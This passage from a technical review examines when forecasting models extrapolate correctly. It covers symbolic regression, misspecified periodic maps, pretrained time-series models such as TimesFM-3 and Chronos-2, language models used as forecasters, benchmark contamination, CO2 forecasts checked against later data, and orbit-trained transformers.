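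Symbolic regression searches over whole formulas instead of weighting a fixed list of terms. PySR, which often found the exact rule in the tables of Cheng and colleagues, works this way. Rocha and colleagues compared such a search with neural networks on sin(x² + y²). They used 1,200 training points in a quarter ring at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin, and tested at distances of 2.2 to 4. Networks of sine units had training errors about 6 to 116 times lower than a ReLU network's. Their errors outside the training range were between 1.10 and 1.31, against 2.33 for the ReLU network, and the sine network that fitted the training data best was among the worst at extrapolating.

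Rocha and colleagues then gave a search program the raw coordinates and a set of operations, and it tried formulas in order of size. It found the correct formula, with an error of about 10⁻¹⁶ outside the training range. On the training data, this formula's squared error was about thirty orders of magnitude below that of the best non-equivalent formula. When the researchers removed sine from the permitted operations, the program returned a wrong formula without warning. A careful user could still have noticed, because the error on the training data was far above the noise level. That check works because the data had practically no noise. With noisy measurements of unknown accuracy, a mediocre fit could come from a wrong formula or from the noise.

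The search also takes a lot of computation, because the number of candidate formulas grows exponentially with their length. With ten operations, there are about 10,000 formulas of length four and a trillion of length twelve. Rocha and colleagues note that symbolic regression programs still miss a substantial fraction of the known equations in benchmarks.

### Partly wrong assumptions

In practice an assumption is often only nearly right. Aguilar and colleagues studied such a case, using a target that repeats with period 2π in each of two inputs. They trained a network on 4,096 points from one period and tested it one full period further along. The network's inputs were the sine and cosine of ωx, where the correct ω is 1. The errors below are root mean squared errors, and predicting the mean everywhere would give 0.369.

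| Supplied frequency ω | Error inside the range | Error one period further |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.258 |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 0.130 |
| 0.98 | 0.006 | 0.052 |
| 1.00 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 1.02 | 0.010 | 0.054 |
| 1.05 | 0.028 | 0.144 |
| 1.10 | 0.071 | 0.298 |
| Raw inputs | 0.012 | 0.554 |

Setting the frequency 10% too low (ω = 0.9) made the error outside the training range about 33 times larger than with the correct map, but did not increase the error inside it. Setting it 10% too high (ω = 1.1) made the error inside the range nine times larger. With ω = 0.9, the training inputs cover only nine tenths of the circle, so each has its own position and the network can fit any values there. With ω = 1.1, they go around more than once, so inputs from opposite ends of the range share a position but have different outputs, and no function of the position can fit both.

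The timing error also grows with distance. If a model's frequency for a yearly cycle is 10% too low, its forecast is a tenth of a cycle behind after one year and half a cycle behind after five, so it predicts a winter low in summer. Even so, in a test one period ahead, a map with a 10% error did much better than no map.

Supplying the correct map for only some of the inputs made extrapolation worse than supplying none. With four inputs whose effects multiply together, the error outside the range was 0.353 with no map, 0.503 with the map for one input, 0.599 for two, 0.535 for three and 0.009 for all four. The errors inside the range were all between 0.009 and 0.019. Aguilar and colleagues attribute the result to the multiplication, which makes every part of the prediction depend on every input. If the effects were added instead, each correct map would probably help on its own.

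A correct assumption can also help with one kind of extrapolation but not another. Rocha and colleagues trained networks on the function 1/r², where r is the distance from the origin. They gave some of the networks only r as input, which builds in the correct assumption that direction does not matter. Those networks were as accurate in unseen directions as in familiar ones, with an error of about 0.05. At unseen distances, their error was 4.88, about twice the 2.42 of ordinary networks.

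Even with the exact map, a model needs enough data. In the periodic experiments with four interacting inputs, the R² outside the range was −0.78 with 81 training points, 0.66 with 256 and 0.99 with 625. These totals are three, four and five points per input, raised to the fourth power, so the number of points needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With eight inputs, 65,536 points gave an R² of only 0.86. Fewer points are needed when fewer inputs interact. When the target combined at most three of the four inputs, 256 points were enough for an R² of 0.99. These failures are easy to detect because the map sends every test point back into the training range, and the R² inside the range was almost identical to the R² outside it in each case.

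Noise also limits the benefit. With four inputs and 4,096 training points, noise of standard deviation 0.1 reduced the R² outside the range from 0.999 to 0.91. At 0.3, slightly more than the spread of the target, R² fell to −1.75. Aguilar and colleagues emphasise that the exact map still beat the raw inputs, which scored −4.72, but at that noise level both were worse than predicting the mean.

### Who has to supply the structure

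Rocha and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from cases like these. They hold that a model generalizes outside its training data only if the representation it uses for prediction is structurally equivalent to the data-generating process, meaning that its parts and the ways they combine correspond to those of the process for every admissible input. If the data come from squaring x, a formula that squares x meets this condition, but a chain of straight line segments fitted to x² does not, however small its error. The condition applies only to the representation used for prediction, so the search for that representation can be approximate.

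They add that when a model mixes exact and fitted parts, a quantity is limited by every fitted part used to compute it. In a Hamiltonian neural network, for instance, the equations of motion are built in, so energy is conserved exactly, but the formula for the energy is fitted, so the predicted path of the object is not exact. In this and their other examples, a person built in the exact part beforehand.

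The first claim is close to a truism if generalizing means being exact at any distance from the data, but it has counterexamples if useful accuracy over a stated distance is enough. The spectral mixture kernel of Wilson and Adams forecast 25 years of rising CO2, although it cannot represent a rise that never ends. An exponent of 1.493 differs from Kepler's 1.5 but is accurate enough out to 20 astronomical units. The fitted part of the network on the circle only approximates the sine, but the network's error stays at 0.3% for any x, because its exact part, the map to the circle, brings every input back into the training range.

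The second claim, that people currently have to supply the structure, can be tested against methods that found some of it themselves. Nobody gave the recurrent networks of Belcak and Wattenhofer a period, and they still continued the signals fairly well. A sine wave sampled at regular intervals satisfies

$$y_{t+1} = (2\cos\omega)\,y_t - y_{t-1},$$

where ω is now the angle by which the wave advances between samples. A model that predicts each value from the last two can therefore learn the frequency as a single coefficient. Its inputs are recent values of the series, and for a periodic signal these stay within the range of the training data. An error in the coefficient makes the forecast drift out of step, and Belcak and Wattenhofer found that a slightly wrong frequency was the most common fault. The assumption that people had built in was that the same rule applies at every step.

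The evolutionary search found periods from in-range data alone, but Belcak and Wattenhofer had supplied the form, a repeating cycle plus a straight trend, and limited the guesses to the interval from which they drew the true periods. The kernel search of Duvenaud and colleagues found how to combine trend and cycle from four kernels that people had chosen. Differentiable inductive logic programming, which Rocha and colleagues discuss as a success, uses gradient descent to find a logical rule and then discards the network. One rule learned from whole numbers from 0 to 6 worked for numbers of any size. This method, too, could only combine the kinds of logical clause its designers allowed.

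So the claim is too strong if it covers frequencies, coefficients and the arrangement of the parts, because searches can already find these. It is better supported for the vocabulary, such as sines, products, repetition and logical clauses. The search for sin(x² + y²) failed when sine was removed from its vocabulary. Rocha and colleagues accept that their preferred methods depend on a vocabulary chosen by people, but reply that ordinary networks also have built-in preferences, spread across the architecture and training procedure where nobody can inspect them. They also argue that a general vocabulary is worth building because it serves many tasks.

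They name several results that would count against them, including a system that becomes exact in one domain after another without a person specifying the structure each time. The coding agents of Suwandi and colleagues come closest, since their best kernel also worked on gases not used in the search. But language models learn the parts of that kernel from human writing, and its forecasts were good, though not exact.

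## Pretrained forecasting models and language models

In the methods described so far, a person chooses either the structural assumptions for the data at hand or the parts from which a search assembles them. A pretrained forecasting model learns most of its assumptions from other series. Its developers train one large network on a huge collection of series, and the network can then forecast a new series without being fitted to it. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for forecasts under planned interventions, counts six such models that can also use related series as inputs, including Amazon's Chronos-2, Google's TimesFM-3 and Mistral's Timestral. Salesforce's Moirai is another pretrained forecasting model.

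### From the series to the forecast

*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) describes how Google's TimesFM-3, released on 31 August 2026, works. The model takes a stretch of the series, called the context, as input. If the trend is strong, it first removes a straight line. It then subtracts the context's average and divides by its spread, and it reverses all these steps on its output. Next, it cuts the context into patches of 32 consecutive observations and turns each patch into a token, a list of numbers that serves the same role as a word in a language model. The 96 months of airline data up to December 1956 make exactly three patches.

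The tokens pass through 20 transformer layers, some of which combine each token with earlier ones, while others combine tokens from related series. The network forecasts in blocks of 64 steps, so one block covers four years of monthly values. For each step it gives nine quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, and the middle one serves as the point forecast. The network has about 330 million parameters, and Google trained it on more than a trillion observations from public time series collections, Wikipedia page views, Google search trends and artificial series.

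The original Chronos is closer to a language model. It rounds each rescaled value to one entry in a fixed list and generates the continuation entry by entry. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) examines a version with a context of 512 observations and a horizon of 64. Moirai predicts a probability distribution for a hidden stretch of the series.

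Rescaling does not bring future values inside the range of the context. The airline counts up to 1956 average 214 thousand, with a standard deviation of about 71.5 thousand, so July 1956 becomes 2.8 and July 1960 would be 5.7, twice the largest value in the context. Removing a straight line first narrows the gap, but Google's engineers built in that structural assumption by hand.

### Why pretraining changes the test

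A model fitted to one series has a clear training range, the months before the cutoff. A pretrained model is given those months as context, but its weights also depend on every series in its training collection. The airline counts after 1956 are outside the context, but the collection may include many tourism, electricity and sales records that also rise steadily, with yearly peaks that grow with the level. The forecast can therefore extrapolate in time and still be close to an interpolation among the training series.

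A good forecast is therefore evidence about the pretraining collection as well as the 96 months. It suggests that pretraining gave the model a suitable assumption about how such a curve continues, much as Goodman's entrenchment justifies extending a pattern because similar patterns have usually continued. To find out what a model assumes, researchers need curves whose correct continuation they know, including some that continue in an unusual way. They also need to check that the answers weren't in the pretraining collection, which may have included the months after December 1956 even if the input series stops there.

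Aguilar and colleagues showed how much the assumption matters by repeating their noise-free sine test on two models with frozen weights. The data ran from −π to π and the forecasts from π to 3π. TimesFM received the values in time order, and TabPFN received them as rows of a table. They measured the errors against the function that produced the data.

| Function | Inputs | TabPFN | TimesFM |
|---|---|---|---|
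| Sine | x or time order only | 226.2% | 8.9% |
| Sine | sin x and cos x | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Degree-9 polynomial | x or time order only | 101.0% | 99.8% |

TimesFM continued a single cycle as a wave, which is correct for the sine. It produced nearly the same wave when the context came from the polynomial. The error was 9.5% against the sine and 99.8% against the polynomial. Pretraining had biased it towards waves, so its success on the sine is no evidence that it had identified the process.

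Logarithms helped less than sines and cosines and, unlike them, leave the test points outside the training range. When continuing x² from 2 to 10, TabPFN's predictions stayed within the range of the training outputs, so its error was 85.4% with logarithms and 80.3% without. TimesFM's error with logarithms was 28.3%, still far above the linear fit's 3.2%.

Sine and cosine inputs can also fail to improve forecasts. When Ebrahim and colleagues gave TimesFM-3 the sine and cosine of the month for simulated monthly series with a yearly cycle, its scaled error (MASE) rose in seven of eight settings, for example from 1.124 to 1.194 with 96 months of data. The inputs probably added little because the contexts already contained at least two full cycles, and because the cycles changed shape over time while the sine and cosine repeated exactly.

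### Trends that flatten too soon

In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built SimpleTimeBench, a set of unit tests based on 28 simple generating processes. The processes fall into five groups: deterministic curves such as straight lines and exponentials, fixed cycles, changing cycles, independent noise, and random processes with memory. Each process supplies 1,024 series of 256 steps, and the model receives the first 208 steps and forecasts the remaining 48. The researchers tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Datadog's Toto.

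All three models tended to err towards the historical mean. On trends and cycles, 69% of Chronos-2's forecast points erred in that direction, as did 66% of Toto's and 80% of Moirai's, where 50% would mean no bias. These percentages don't reflect the size of the errors. On straight lines, Chronos-2 erred towards the mean 98% of the time, but its error was only about 1% of the error from predicting the historical mean. Chronos-2 did much worse on exponential growth, where the true curve moved 1.9 times as far from step to step as its forecast, and its error was 37% of the error from repeating the last value.

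Fine-tuning, or further training on a chosen data set, could fix some of this. When Ghoroghchian and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 on exponential series alone, three measures of error and damping improved by more than 50%. Rescaling the inputs therefore doesn't make exponential growth impossible to forecast. After fine-tuning on the deterministic curves together, the model still did well on constants, lines and staircases, and its bias towards the mean on exponentials improved by 26%.

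Training on the whole suite reduced the median percentage error only from 0.58 to 0.52, and the error relative to repeating the last value only from 0.63 to 0.61. Ghoroghchian and colleagues suspect that the architecture cannot hold so many simple patterns at once, but say longer training might help. The averages are weak evidence for such a limit because 15 of the 28 processes are random, and no amount of training could make their future values predictable from their past.

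Chronos-2 also failed to copy from a second series. In one set of tests, it received an exact copy of the target running 48 steps ahead, so its inputs contained the whole answer. With this copy, its error on random walks relative to repeating the last value fell only from 1.02 to 0.98. When it received a copy with no delay, including the future values, it forecast almost perfectly. Chronos-2 could use known future inputs, but it did not work out the delay from past values.

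*Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherifa, 2026) directly measured how much forecasts flatten trends. It used artificial series with a known trend, a seasonal pattern and noise, and divided the slope of each 24-step forecast by the true slope. A ratio of 1 means the forecast has the correct slope, and 0 means it is flat. Chronos-Bolt is a faster, patch-based version of Chronos. The two classical methods are Theta and exponential smoothing with a linear trend (ETS).

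| True trend | Chronos-Bolt | Theta | ETS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.80 | 0.66 | 1.02 |
| Rise that levels off | 0.49 | 1.16 | 1.34 |
| Exponential | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.98 |

ETS forecast a straight trend, so it could have followed the exponentials this closely only if they were nearly linear over the 24 steps. Even so, Chronos-Bolt produced only about a third of the slope.

A flat forecast is often sensible, because many trends in real data stop. Cherifa's other experiment used 36 series from 19 public data sets, with eight forecasts per series for each of six methods, or 1,728 in total. Chronos-Bolt had the lowest average scaled error, 1.187, against 1.337 for Theta, 1.439 for the seasonal-naive forecast and 1.656 for ETS. Cherifa then divided the series at the median of a measure of trend strength,

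$$F_T = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R_t)}{\mathrm{Var}(T_t + R_t)}\right),$$

where $T_t$ is the trend and $R_t$ is what remains after removing the trend and the season. The pretrained models won 78% of the series with weaker trends and 44% of those with stronger ones. Against ETS, Chronos-Bolt scored 0.982 to 1.671 on the weaker trends. On the stronger ones it scored 1.393 to 1.641, a difference that could be due to chance.

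The airline series has the strongest trend in the collection, with an $F_T$ of 0.996. ETS (0.685) and Chronos-Bolt (0.688) tied on it, while Theta scored 0.934 and the seasonal-naive forecast 1.313. The series covers 144 months, so its eight non-overlapping test periods must each be shorter than 18 months and are probably one year long. The tie is therefore weak evidence about four-year forecasts, where a slope that is too flat would cause larger errors. The study also used only the small Chronos models.

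Forecasts of other patterns fail more abruptly. In *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models*, Jander, van Heeswijk and Mes (2026) changed one parameter of a simulated process at a time, kept the noise the same, and measured whether the forecast changed accordingly. Each model received 200 steps and forecast the next 200. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 mostly preserved trends and regular waves. Both failed on a series that reversed direction after a fixed number of steps, and TimesFM-2.5 also failed on one that climbed to a threshold and then dropped to zero. Jander and colleagues also report that both models overestimate persistence, the tendency of a value to stay near the previous one. This finding is less convincing because many of those forecasts were nearly flat, and small ripples in a flat line can produce a high estimate of persistence.

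### TimesFM-3 against classical models

Ebrahim and colleagues generated their own data so that no test series could have been in Google's training collection. They simulated nine processes, including seasonal series, a sudden jump in level, S-shaped growth and sporadic demand. They made 200 series for each process at each of four lengths (24, 48, 96 and 200 steps), for a total of 7,200 series in 36 scenarios. They fixed the main comparison, with a 12-step horizon, before producing any forecasts. AutoARIMA and AutoETS automatically choose a classical model for each series. The table shows each method's error divided by that of the best method in the same scenario.

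| Method | Median scenario | Worst scenario |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 1.01 | 1.31 |
| AutoARIMA | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Average of Theta, AutoETS and AutoARIMA | 1.11 | 3.00 |
| AutoETS | 1.19 | 3.50 |
| Seasonal-naive | 1.20 | 5.65 |
| Theta | 1.25 | 4.69 |

TimesFM-3 was the most accurate method in 16 scenarios. Classical methods were the most accurate in the other 20, with AutoARIMA best in ten of them. The advantage of TimesFM-3 was that it never failed badly. Pretraining alone does not explain this, because Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and two other pretrained models had worst ratios between 2.18 and 3.06, about the same as AutoARIMA's 2.22 or worse.

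On one simulated seasonal process, which model was more accurate depended on the amount of data. With 24 months, or two yearly cycles, AutoARIMA never chose a seasonal model, and its scaled error was 2.28 against 1.32 for TimesFM-3. With at least four cycles, AutoARIMA's error was 21 to 24% lower than TimesFM-3's. A pretrained model can use what it has already learned about yearly cycles, which helps most when the series contains few of them. Eight years of airline data are in the range where AutoARIMA did better, but its model family included the true process in the simulation and might not include the process behind the airline series.

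The protection also disappeared at longer horizons. In a 48-step version added later, AutoARIMA had the smaller worst case over steps 25 to 48. On S-shaped growth that had already levelled off near 200, the pretrained models forecast a fall. By step 48 their average forecasts were 128 for TimesFM-3, 146 for Chronos-2 and 98 for TimesFM-2.5. Their scaled errors were 8.37, 5.30 and 12.22, against 2.51 for AutoARIMA and 1.11 for repeating the last value. Ebrahim and colleagues could not establish the cause. The downward forecasts are consistent with the pull towards the historical mean in SimpleTimeBench, since the history contained many lower values, but this explanation is a guess.

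### Language models as forecasters

A general language model can also forecast, because a series of numbers can be written as text. In *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2023) rescaled each series and wrote its values as digits, with commas between time steps. For GPT-3, they put spaces between digits so that the model would process each one separately. They had the model continue the text 20 times and used the median at each step as the forecast. Without any training on the series, GPT-3 and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 had the best or second-best average error on each of three benchmark collections.

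One of those collections includes the airline series, with the last fifth (about 29 months) held out. The forecast continued both the trend and the yearly cycle, and its uncertainty grew as it went further ahead. Gruver and colleagues attribute such results to language models' bias toward simple and repetitive continuations. To test this, they took noisy data from x + cos x, fitted formulas of different lengths to the first 70% of the points, and computed the probability GPT-3 assigned to each formula's continuation. The most probable continuations came from formulas that balanced accuracy against length. GPT-3 did worse on exponential growth and on combinations of patterns.

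They considered memorisation of the test data unlikely, because their number format is unusual and the series are probably rare in the training text. The second reason is weak for the airline series, which comes with R and appears in many tutorials. They also tested GPT-3 on three series recorded after its training data ended: traffic in Istanbul, a share price and Turkish power demand. It remained competitive, so it can forecast without having memorised the answers, but it is still unclear how much memorisation contributed to the airline forecast.

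Later evidence is less favourable. According to *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Tan and colleagues found in 2024 that removing or replacing the language model inside several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged. Those systems combine a language model with other trained parts, so the result does not apply directly to Gruver's method of continuing text. In *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026), Liu, Yan and colleagues prompted two newer language models with the past values of 10,000 test stretches from 20 data sets. The errors are relative to the seasonal-naive forecast, which scores 1.

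| Model | Short horizon | Medium | Long | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | 0.750 | 0.795 | 0.823 | 0.780 |
| Moirai-2 | 0.740 | 0.798 | 0.852 | 0.782 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.764 | 0.803 | 0.848 | 0.795 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.851 | 1.071 | 1.049 | 0.953 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.967 | 1.325 | 1.206 | 1.109 |

The researchers had kept only stretches on which leading pretrained forecasters made large errors. This selection works against the specialised models, which makes their lead more convincing. In another condition, the language models also received a description of what actually happened next, such as the highest and lowest future values and the timing of sudden shifts, and GPT-5.6 Sol's error fell by 40.7%. This condition tests whether a model can turn known facts into numbers, not whether it can forecast.

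### Direct and indirect leakage

In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of contamination, direct leakage, in which the training collection includes the test series itself, and indirect leakage, in which it includes a related series from the same period. For example, a model trained on the German stock index through the crash of early 2020 could reproduce the shape of the crash when forecasting the American index for the same months.

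Direct leakage is hard to rule out by reading lists of data sets. Meyer and colleagues checked 401 data sets against the training data of 22 pretrained models and found that only 6% appeared in none of it. Copies also circulate under different names and scales. One electricity data set is part of another with every value divided by 1,000.

Testing only on data recorded after a model's release rules out direct leakage, but new data may be easier or harder for unrelated reasons. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by using American rain gauges. The Chronos training files contain daily records from one group of gauges but not from neighbouring gauges in the same network. They matched 299 stretches of 576 days to the training files value by value, and compared them with 300 stretches from the neighbouring gauges in the same years, 2010 to 2014.

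Chronos did slightly worse on the gauges in its training data than on the others. These gauges were harder to forecast, and five models from other families, whose published training lists do not include them, also did worse on them. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues calculated the largest advantage that Chronos could have gained from training on those exact records and still be consistent with the data. It was about 5% of Chronos's training error measure, or up to 5.7% when they allowed for neighbouring gauges recording the same storms. This limit does not cover general familiarity with American rainfall, which would have helped on both groups.

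MASE could not have shown any advantage, because about 73% of the days were dry and the median forecast was therefore almost always zero. The 46-million-parameter Chronos had the same MASE as always forecasting no rain.

Yang and colleagues also created leakage on purpose. They added copies of chosen rainfall stretches to a training set, continued training six models on it, and counted how many times a model had to process a stretch before it fitted it noticeably better than similar new ones. Near-duplicates were series with a correlation of 0.99 to the original, and blends mixed the original with another series. The table gives the smallest number of repetitions that had a detectable effect in the main experiment, which tested 10 to 320 repetitions.

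| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | none | none |
| Chronos, 709 million | 20 | none | none |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | none | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small version | none | none | none |

When the researchers measured after every pass through the data, the larger Chronos model showed an effect after 8 repetitions. They estimate that the original Chronos training covered each day of these rain records about once, which would explain the small gap. A model would probably need more repetitions in ordinary pretraining, because the test conditions favoured memorisation. The copies made up 19% of a small training set and came last.

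### Methods for detecting contamination

A model can forecast a smooth seasonal series well without having been trained on it, so a low error does not prove contamination. In *TSFMAudit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) therefore measure how a model changes during a short round of fine-tuning on the suspect data. They expect a model already trained on the data to reduce its error quickly while its weights change little. To account for data that are simply easy, they compare the model with similar ones that were not trained on the data. They set the threshold so that it flags none of the clean data sets used for calibration. Across six models and 187 data sets, their method detected contamination more reliably than ten alternatives adapted from work on language models. The contamination labels came from the developers' lists of training sources, so any errors in those lists could affect the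 scores.

Yang and colleagues tried to identify which rain gauges were in the training data, using four scores based on a model's error and also the movement of the weights alone. None of these methods worked, though they did identify deliberately planted copies. A negative result may therefore mean that there was too little repetition to leave a trace.

Language models need different checks. *Elephants Never Forget* (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 20 days of financial series and had them predict the next day. Their performance differed sharply before and after 2021, when their training data ended. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) tested models on newly generated samples from Gaussian processes and on stock prices from after all the models' training data ended. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of economic forecasts,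 recommends prompts that contain only a date. If a model answers these better than a model trained only on text from before that date, the first model must have stored the outcome.

### What this means for the airline and CO2 scores

A score on the airline series is doubtful even if no one has detected contamination, but how much contamination improves such scores has to be inferred. The rain gauge result probably does not apply to the airline series, because Chronos was trained on each day of the rain gauge records about once, while the airline series exists in many copies. The airline series is also short, with 144 values against a Chronos context of 512, so a model that samples it during training is likely to process most of it each time. A language model may have been trained on hundreds of documents that contain it.

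Multiplying the airline counts by a constant would not prevent recall by a forecaster that rescales its inputs. As Li, Xie and colleagues ran it, the fine-tuning audit required at least 30 series of at least 152 observations each, but the airline record is a single series of 144. A simple check on a language model would be to ask it for the July 1960 figure without giving it any history. New artificial series with a trend and a growing cycle would better test the skill the airline series is supposed to measure, because the modeller would know the correct continuation and no model could have stored the values.

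Forecasts of past decades at Mauna Loa have the same problem as the airline scores, but the record is still growing, and values measured after a model's release cannot have been in its training data. For TimesFM-3, only a few months of such values exist so far, too few to test the trend. The original Chronos models date from before June 2024, so they allow a clean test on more than two years of data.

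Even two years may be too short to expose a flattened trend. If Chronos-Bolt underestimated the recent rise of 2.4 ppm a year by 20%, as it did the slopes of straight lines in Cherifa's experiment, its forecast would be about 1 ppm too low after two years and 12 ppm too low after 25.

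## When an extrapolation score misleads about structure

A researcher who scored a CO2 forecast over only two years might credit the model with a trend it does not have. Conversely, a model with the right equations can forecast badly when the process changes or small errors grow. The CO2 record since 2003 illustrates the first problem, and airline traffic since 1960 illustrates the second.

### Old CO2 forecasts and later measurements

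The Gaussian processes in the standard CO2 examples predict concentration from the date, with no input for emissions or plant growth. In *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, Rasmussen and Williams (2006) used measurements up to the end of 2003 and plotted a forecast with a 95% band for the next 20 years, which have now passed.

A much cruder model makes a useful comparison. A parabola fitted by least squares to NOAA's yearly averages for 1959 to 2003 is

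$$c(\tau) = 339.85 + 1.379\,\tau + 0.01146\,\tau^2,$$

where τ is the number of years since 1981. The textbook shows its forecast as a graph, so the last column below is a rough reconstruction, probably right to within 1 or 2 ppm. It applies the textbook's trend term, which scikit-learn lists with a size of 66 ppm and a length-scale of 67 years, to the same yearly averages. It takes the average of the data, about 341 ppm, as the prior mean and treats irregularities of a few years as noise.

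| Year | Yearly average (ppm) | Parabola | Textbook trend, reconstructed, with 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 385.8 | 385.4 | 383 ± 3 |
| 2013 | 396.7 | 395.7 | 391 ± 4 |
| 2018 | 408.7 | 406.6 | 398 ± 6 |
| 2023 | 421.1 | 418.0 | 404 ± 9 |
| 2026 | 429.4 (projected) | 425.1 | 408 ± 11 |

The 2026 value is a projection with an uncertainty of 0.6 ppm, published in February by the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, in *Atmospheric carbon dioxide rise to remain too fast* (2026). It fits the measurements so far. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports a May peak of 432.0 ppm from the Scripps instruments and 432.3 ppm from NOAA's, and the May value is normally about 3 ppm above the yearly average.

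The parabola passes this test easily. After 20 years, during which the concentration rose by 45 ppm, it was 3 ppm too low. Adding the average seasonal cycle would give a decent monthly forecast, with small errors because the seasonal swing widened from 5.8 ppm in 1960 to 7.0 ppm in 2022 (Rasmussen 2025, *Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Growth Rate*). Yet the model is just three numbers and a repeated cycle, and does not represent fuel burning or plant growth. It succeeded because emissions grew fairly smoothly and the land and oceans kept absorbing about half of them. The spectral mixture kernel's 25-year success on the same record has the same explanation.

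The textbook trend did worse, although its kernel was designed much more carefully. By 2013 the measurements were above its 95% band, and by 2023 they were about 17 ppm above its central forecast. Even with a length-scale of 67 years, the squared exponential pulls its rising forecast back towards the average. Engels and Fonnesbeck (2022), in *Gaussian Process for CO2 at Mauna Loa*, refitted a close variant of the model to data up to the end of 2003 and found the same bias. Monthly CO2 first reached 400 ppm in May 2013, but the upper edge of their band did not reach that level until May 2015. They suggest that the prior mean of zero pulled the forecast down, and that their band was too narrow because they used a single best value for each kernel parameter.

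Rasmussen's newer model replaces this trend with random walks that start in 1750 at the pre-industrial level of 280 ppm. With the fitted parameters, the central forecast of the trend beyond the last measurement is exactly a parabola. In July 2025 the model predicted that CO2 would reach 450 ppm in October 2033, give or take 17 months. This forecast will probably be better than the one from 2006, but the model's only input is still the date.

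### Orbits without gravity

A more complicated model can also predict accurately without learning the mechanism. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. Each system was represented as a sequence of positions of its sun and up to ten planets, and the model learned to predict the next position. On solar systems not in its training data, its R² was above 0.9999, and it could continue an orbit accurately for a long time.

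Johannes Kepler could have done this in the seventeenth century. Kepler's laws describe the shape and timing of each orbit without any notion of force, while Isaac Newton's law of gravitation,

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

gives the force between two bodies from their masses and their distance r. It explains the orbits and also applies to problems other than orbits. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know which kind of knowledge the transformer had.

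They call their method an inductive bias probe. The researcher first names a candidate world model, meaning a set of states that is supposed to determine everything else. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researcher then makes many small data sets whose outputs depend only on the state, trains a fresh copy of the model on each, and looks at how each copy extrapolates to other inputs. If the model organises its inputs by state, two inputs with the same state should get the same prediction, whatever small data set the copy was trained on. With a finite number of states and yes-or-no outputs, this is the probability

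$$\Pr\left(\hat m_D(x) = \hat m_D(x') \mid \phi(x) = \phi(x')\right),$$

where $\hat m_D$ is the model after training on the small data set D and φ(x) is the state of input x. A second quantity measures how often the predictions differ when the states differ, since a model that always gave the same answer would otherwise get a perfect score.

For the orbits, Vafa and colleagues made 100 data sets of 100 examples each, whose outputs were linear functions of the state. They compared the transformer with an oracle, a simple model that receives the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

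They also trained it to predict the force itself, then used PySR to search for a formula that reproduced its predictions. They repeated this on five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not contain the distance. The same search on the oracle's predictions found the correct law every time.

A planet's own mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, but the force is proportional to that mass, so the transformer may have lacked the information to predict the force. Vafa and colleagues therefore included two force values from each test orbit in the training set, which is enough to calculate the masses for someone who knows the law. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, where each body visibly moves the other, and it did no better.

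A better reason for caution is that the training task did not reward a model for representing forces. The simulations left out the planets' pull on one another and generated each path by solving Kepler's equation. The experiment therefore shows that a model can predict orbits very well without learning Newton's law, but not that a transformer could never learn it. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) calls the reason for the failure unclear and looks for it in the model's inductive biases. Vafa and colleagues cite work by Lemos and colleagues in which a network with Newton's laws of motion built in did recover the law of gravitation from orbits.

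The probe gave similar results on the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces and the model is given only the list of moves. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal next move about 90% of the time. On the probe, it gave the same answer to identical positions about as consistently as an untrained transformer (0.70 against 0.71, where 1 is perfect). It was worse than the untrained transformer at telling different positions apart (0.62 against 0.84). Models of this kind tended to group positions with the same legal moves, which is enough to predict a legal move.

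### Airline traffic after 1960

The airline series ends in December 1960, and nobody can extend it month by month because it is unclear exactly which flights it counted. Official US totals for all passengers on US airlines, domestic and international, show how air travel in general changed. The yearly average of the airline series grew by 12.8% a year between 1949 and 1960, and the last column extends that rate.

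| Year | Passengers on US airlines (millions) | Multiple of 1960 | Multiple at 12.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 58 | 1 | 1 |
| 1970 | 170 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 1978 | 275 | 4.7 | 8.7 |
| 2000 | 666 | 11.5 | 123 |
| 2001 | 622 | 10.7 | 139 |
| 2019 | about 925 | 16 | about 1,200 |
| 2020 | about 369 | 6.4 | about 1,400 |

Extending the exponential trend would have given nearly correct forecasts for ten years. Growth then slowed, as it must in any market that eventually runs out of new customers. The resulting error comes from the model itself, because growth of 12.8% a year was never a permanent feature of air travel.

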